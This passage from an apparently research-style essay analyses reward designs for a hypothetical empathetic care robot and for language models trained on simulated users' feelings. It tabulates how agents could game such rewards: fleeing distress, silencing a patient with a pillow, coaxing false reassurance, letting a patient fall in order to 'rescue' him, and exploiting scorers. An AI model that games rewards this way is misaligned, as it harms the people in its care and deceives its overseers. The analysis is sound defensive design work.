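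A simpler precaution is to stop the agent's reward from shaping the estimator. Yoshida and Man did this by training their decoder separately. Tong and colleagues had their agent learn to value other people's situations from randomly generated rewards, so that its own task wouldn't bias those values. Either method keeps the agent from learning to judge a patient comfortable because that judgment raises its reward.

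A fixed estimator can still be wrong. Opryshko and colleagues froze the reward model after its early training, without using their check. This was enough in five of their seven tasks but failed badly where the model contained errors. *Echo-N1*, a 2025 paper on training language models to hold empathetic conversations, reports a similar problem. A model trained against one scoring system learned to exploit it severely. Comparing replies with a reference answer and grading them only pass or fail, instead of on a fine scale, made the training more robust.

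### Charging for exits

A designer can also keep the robot's self-relief reward but make escape less attractive. In the worked example, the robot helps if leaving through the open door carries an extra penalty of more than 2.5.

However, every other way of relieving the distress needs its own charge. Suppose the designer adds 3 to the penalty for leaving and 3 to the penalty for lowering the weight, but forgets about the pillow:

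| Action | Original penalty | With the charges |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the nurse | 3 | 3 |
| Leave through the open door | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Turn down the weight and stay | 2 | 5 |
| Silence the patient with the pillow | 1 | 1 |
| Stay and do nothing | 5 | 5 |

The robot now uses the pillow. Leaving would have been safer for the patient, so blocking a harmless way to escape distress can push an agent toward a harmful one. Osei's penalties for covering dirt had the same weakness.

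The penalties also have to grow with the effort helping takes. If fetching the nurse took 4 units of effort, a penalty of 3 for leaving would no longer be enough. If it took more than 5, no penalty for leaving would make the robot help, because it could stay and do nothing.

The example also assumes that the robot can reach a nurse without using the door it would escape through. If both trips use the same door, a penalty for opening it applies to both. With a door penalty of 3, helping carries a total penalty of 6 and leaving 3.5. With a door penalty of 5, the robot does nothing. The designer would have to penalize the robot only for leaving without getting help, which requires a way to tell whether the patient was helped. It would then be simpler to reward the robot for the patient's condition.

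Metoyer's maze experiments support penalizing the reset, since a moderate penalty made every run succeed. But the right penalty depended on the task. In the simplified maze, the penalty at which the best policy no longer used the reset rose from about 0.011 to 0.035 when needs grew four times as fast.

If designers remove an exit, they don't have to decide how large a penalty to set for using it. Anthropic's rule against ending a conversation with a user in crisis removes one kind of exit, and a hospital could remove another by sending each patient's monitor readings to the robot wherever it went. The robot could no longer avoid the signal by leaving, but it could still turn down its response or silence the patient.

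### Approval and confirmation

A designer could add a reward for helping instead of penalizing each exit. *Social drives 1* describes what Byrnes calls Approval Reward: we feel good when friends and people we admire think well of us, for example because we helped them, and bad when they blame us. It can work without an audience, because people enjoy imagining that others would see them as compassionate.

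Suppose approval is worth 3 to the care robot. This cancels the effort of fetching the nurse, so helping has a total penalty of 0 and beats leaving, muting and the pillow, without the designer having to list the exits. But the robot may find an easier way to win approval. If coaxing the patient into saying he feels better takes only 1 unit of effort, the robot can do that and then leave, for a total penalty of 1 + 0.5 − 3 = −1.5. A negative penalty is a net reward, so appearing to help is now the best choice.

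Approval can also discourage the robot from approaching a patient whose problem is hard to solve. Byrnes discusses a common observation that people blame anyone who gets involved with a problem without fully solving it, even if they improved things. He suggests that people judge how sympathetic someone is by how she behaves around suffering, so they have no basis for judging someone who never came near it. People also give credit for visible effort, so someone who makes a show of having tried everything may escape blame even if the problem remains.

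Byrnes's theory of Approval Reward hasn't been tested in a machine, but researchers have trained language models on a simulated person's reaction to them. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) had the model Qwen2.5-7B talk with simulated users with problems such as academic stress and conflicts with other people. Another language model played each user, with a personality, a goal and a hidden intention. It updated the user's emotion score, from 0 to 100, after every reply. The final score, divided by 100, was the reward for the conversation.

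This is close to an other-state reward, except that the other person is simulated and the reward covers only feelings. If the model drives the user away, the conversation ends early with an emotion score of 0 and the model gets no reward. After training, the model's average score on a test of emotional support rose from 13.3 to 79.2, and the share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76 to 9 percent.

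The result is good evidence that rewarding a model according to someone else's feelings can teach it to improve them, at least in simulation. But the same language model played the users in training and, by default, in the test, so some of the gain may come from learning what works on that particular simulator. The model also shifted from offering solutions toward empathy. Many of the users may have wanted that, but a reward based only on feelings can't distinguish comfort that meets a need from comfort that makes someone stop mentioning it. When the researchers didn't require the model to reason before replying, training tended to produce safe, generic reassurances.

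*Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to make such rewards more sensitive to what a person needs. A separate model writes new scoring criteria for each turn of a conversation, since someone may want to be heard at first and advised later. The researchers train this model in advance, then freeze it. Adding it to Wang and colleagues' method improved results on three benchmarks, according to three AI judges. The researchers warn, however, that a reward like this can make a model more persuasive as well as more supportive, and they recommend watching for manipulation and over-reliance.

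A designer could reduce the incentive to coax people by treating what they say as evidence instead of as the reward. Everitt and colleagues analyze agents that use feedback to learn what a user wants. Under their assumptions, such an agent has an incentive to make the feedback more informative, but not more flattering. That incentive could still lead to bad behavior, and they mention an agent that forcefully interrogates its user. The designer also has to specify correctly how people's feedback relates to what they want, and a patient who says he is fine to avoid being a burden would mislead the robot.

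### Rewarding improvement

A designer could also remove the homeostatic reward's penalty for rising distress and reward only improvement, because the penalty gives the robot a reason to avoid patients. Suppose the robot earns 5 when the patient's distress falls from 1 to 0 and loses nothing when it rises. After subtracting 3 for effort, fetching the nurse now earns 5 − 3 = 2. Entering a room full of suffering patients no longer reduces the robot's reward and gives it a chance to earn more.

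The first problem is that the patient will recover after ten steps even without help. If the reward doesn't depend on what caused the improvement, the robot can wait and earn about 4.5 at a discount factor of 0.99, more than twice what it would earn by helping. The designer can fix this by rewarding the robot only for the difference it makes compared with doing nothing, as Tong and colleagues' empathy reward does. If each step of distress prevented is worth 0.5, fetching the nurse earns 10 × 0.5 − 3 = 2, waiting earns 0, and leaving loses 0.5.

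The second problem is that an agent rewarded for relieving distress can gain by letting it arise. Suppose a patient is about to fall, and the robot can steady him with 0.2 units of effort. The table compares steadying him with letting him fall and then fetching the nurse.

| Reward | Steady the patient | Let him fall, then help |
|---|---|---|
| 5 for improvement, no charge for worsening | −0.2 | 5 − 3 = 2 |
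| 5 for improvement, charge of 5 for worsening | −0.2 | −5 + 5 − 3 = −3 |
| 0.5 for each step of distress prevented, compared with doing nothing | 5 − 0.2 = 4.8 | 5 − 3 = 2 |

Without a penalty for worsening, the robot lets the patient fall. It could even push him repeatedly, as long as each push took less than 2 units of effort. A penalty for worsening removes this incentive because the penalty when he gets worse cancels the reward when he gets better. The penalty must apply when the patient gets worse, not when the robot finds out, or the robot will again have a motive to stay away.

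The comparison with doing nothing gives the best result, but only if the robot can predict the fall. If its estimator detects distress only after it has begun, the robot gets no reward for steadying the patient and again gets more by letting him fall. The comparison must also count harm as a loss, as Tong and colleagues' formula does, or the robot could increase its reward by pushing him.

Metoyer's agents did something similar when they kept dropping a key to pick it up again. When Metoyer instead rewarded each kind of event only once per episode, the agents learned to solve the maze. The agents also didn't need recurring discomfort to learn quickly. Those whose needs grew back first solved the maze after a median of about 312,000 steps, compared with about 283,000 for those whose needs didn't. A limit of one reward per patient would stop the care robot from repeatedly pushing the same patient,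 but the robot would then have no reason to help if he later fell by himself.

Rewarding improvement also removes the robot's reason to mute the patient's distress. If it lowered its weight on that distress to 0.1, relieving all ten steps would earn only 1. It would earn more by raising the weight, or by believing that patients are suffering more than they are, and might then summon nurses for minor discomfort. Current-reward-function optimization would remove the incentive to raise the weight, and a separately trained estimator would make it harder to profit from exaggerated beliefs.

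### Combining the designs

The designs protect against different kinds of looking away, so a designer would probably need several of them. Everitt and colleagues point out that belief-based rewards and current-reward-function optimization are compatible. Together, the two would give the robot little reason to leave, cover its camera or turn down its concern. But they would not guarantee that it helps when helping is too demanding, as it was in Sanyal's corridor when both agents used energy quickly.

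Silencing the source is the hardest failure to prevent, because a robot that remembers only the patient's moans can still relieve its own distress by muffling them with a pillow. None of the designs by itself gives the robot an estimate of the patient's condition that reflects the broken leg as well as the moans.

| Design | Avoiding | Muting | Reinterpreting | Silencing the source | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
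| Reward a persistent belief about the other | Prevents it if beliefs are accurate | Leaves it open | Leaves it open | Prevents it only if the belief covers the need | Mostly theoretical |
| Fix the estimator or train it separately | Leaves it open | Leaves it open | Stops reward from distorting the estimate, but not other errors | Leaves it open | Experiments in simulations and dialogue training |
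| Current-reward-function optimization | Leaves it open | Prevents it | Prevents it only if the agent's model of the world has the same protection | Leaves it open | Theoretical, with tests of a related method in small games and robot simulations |
| Charge for exits or remove them | Prevents known forms | Prevents known forms | Hard to detect and charge for | Prevents known forms | Maze experiments on a lone agent's needs |
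| Add approval or confirmation | Discourages it if others notice | Gives another reason to help | Gives another reason to help | Can reward false reassurance | Theoretical for Approval Reward, experimental for simulated users' feelings |
| Reward improvement compared with doing nothing | Makes helping pay more than leaving | Reverses the motive, so the agent may exaggerate | Reverses the motive, so the agent may exaggerate | Prevents it only if the estimate covers the need | Small grid simulations |
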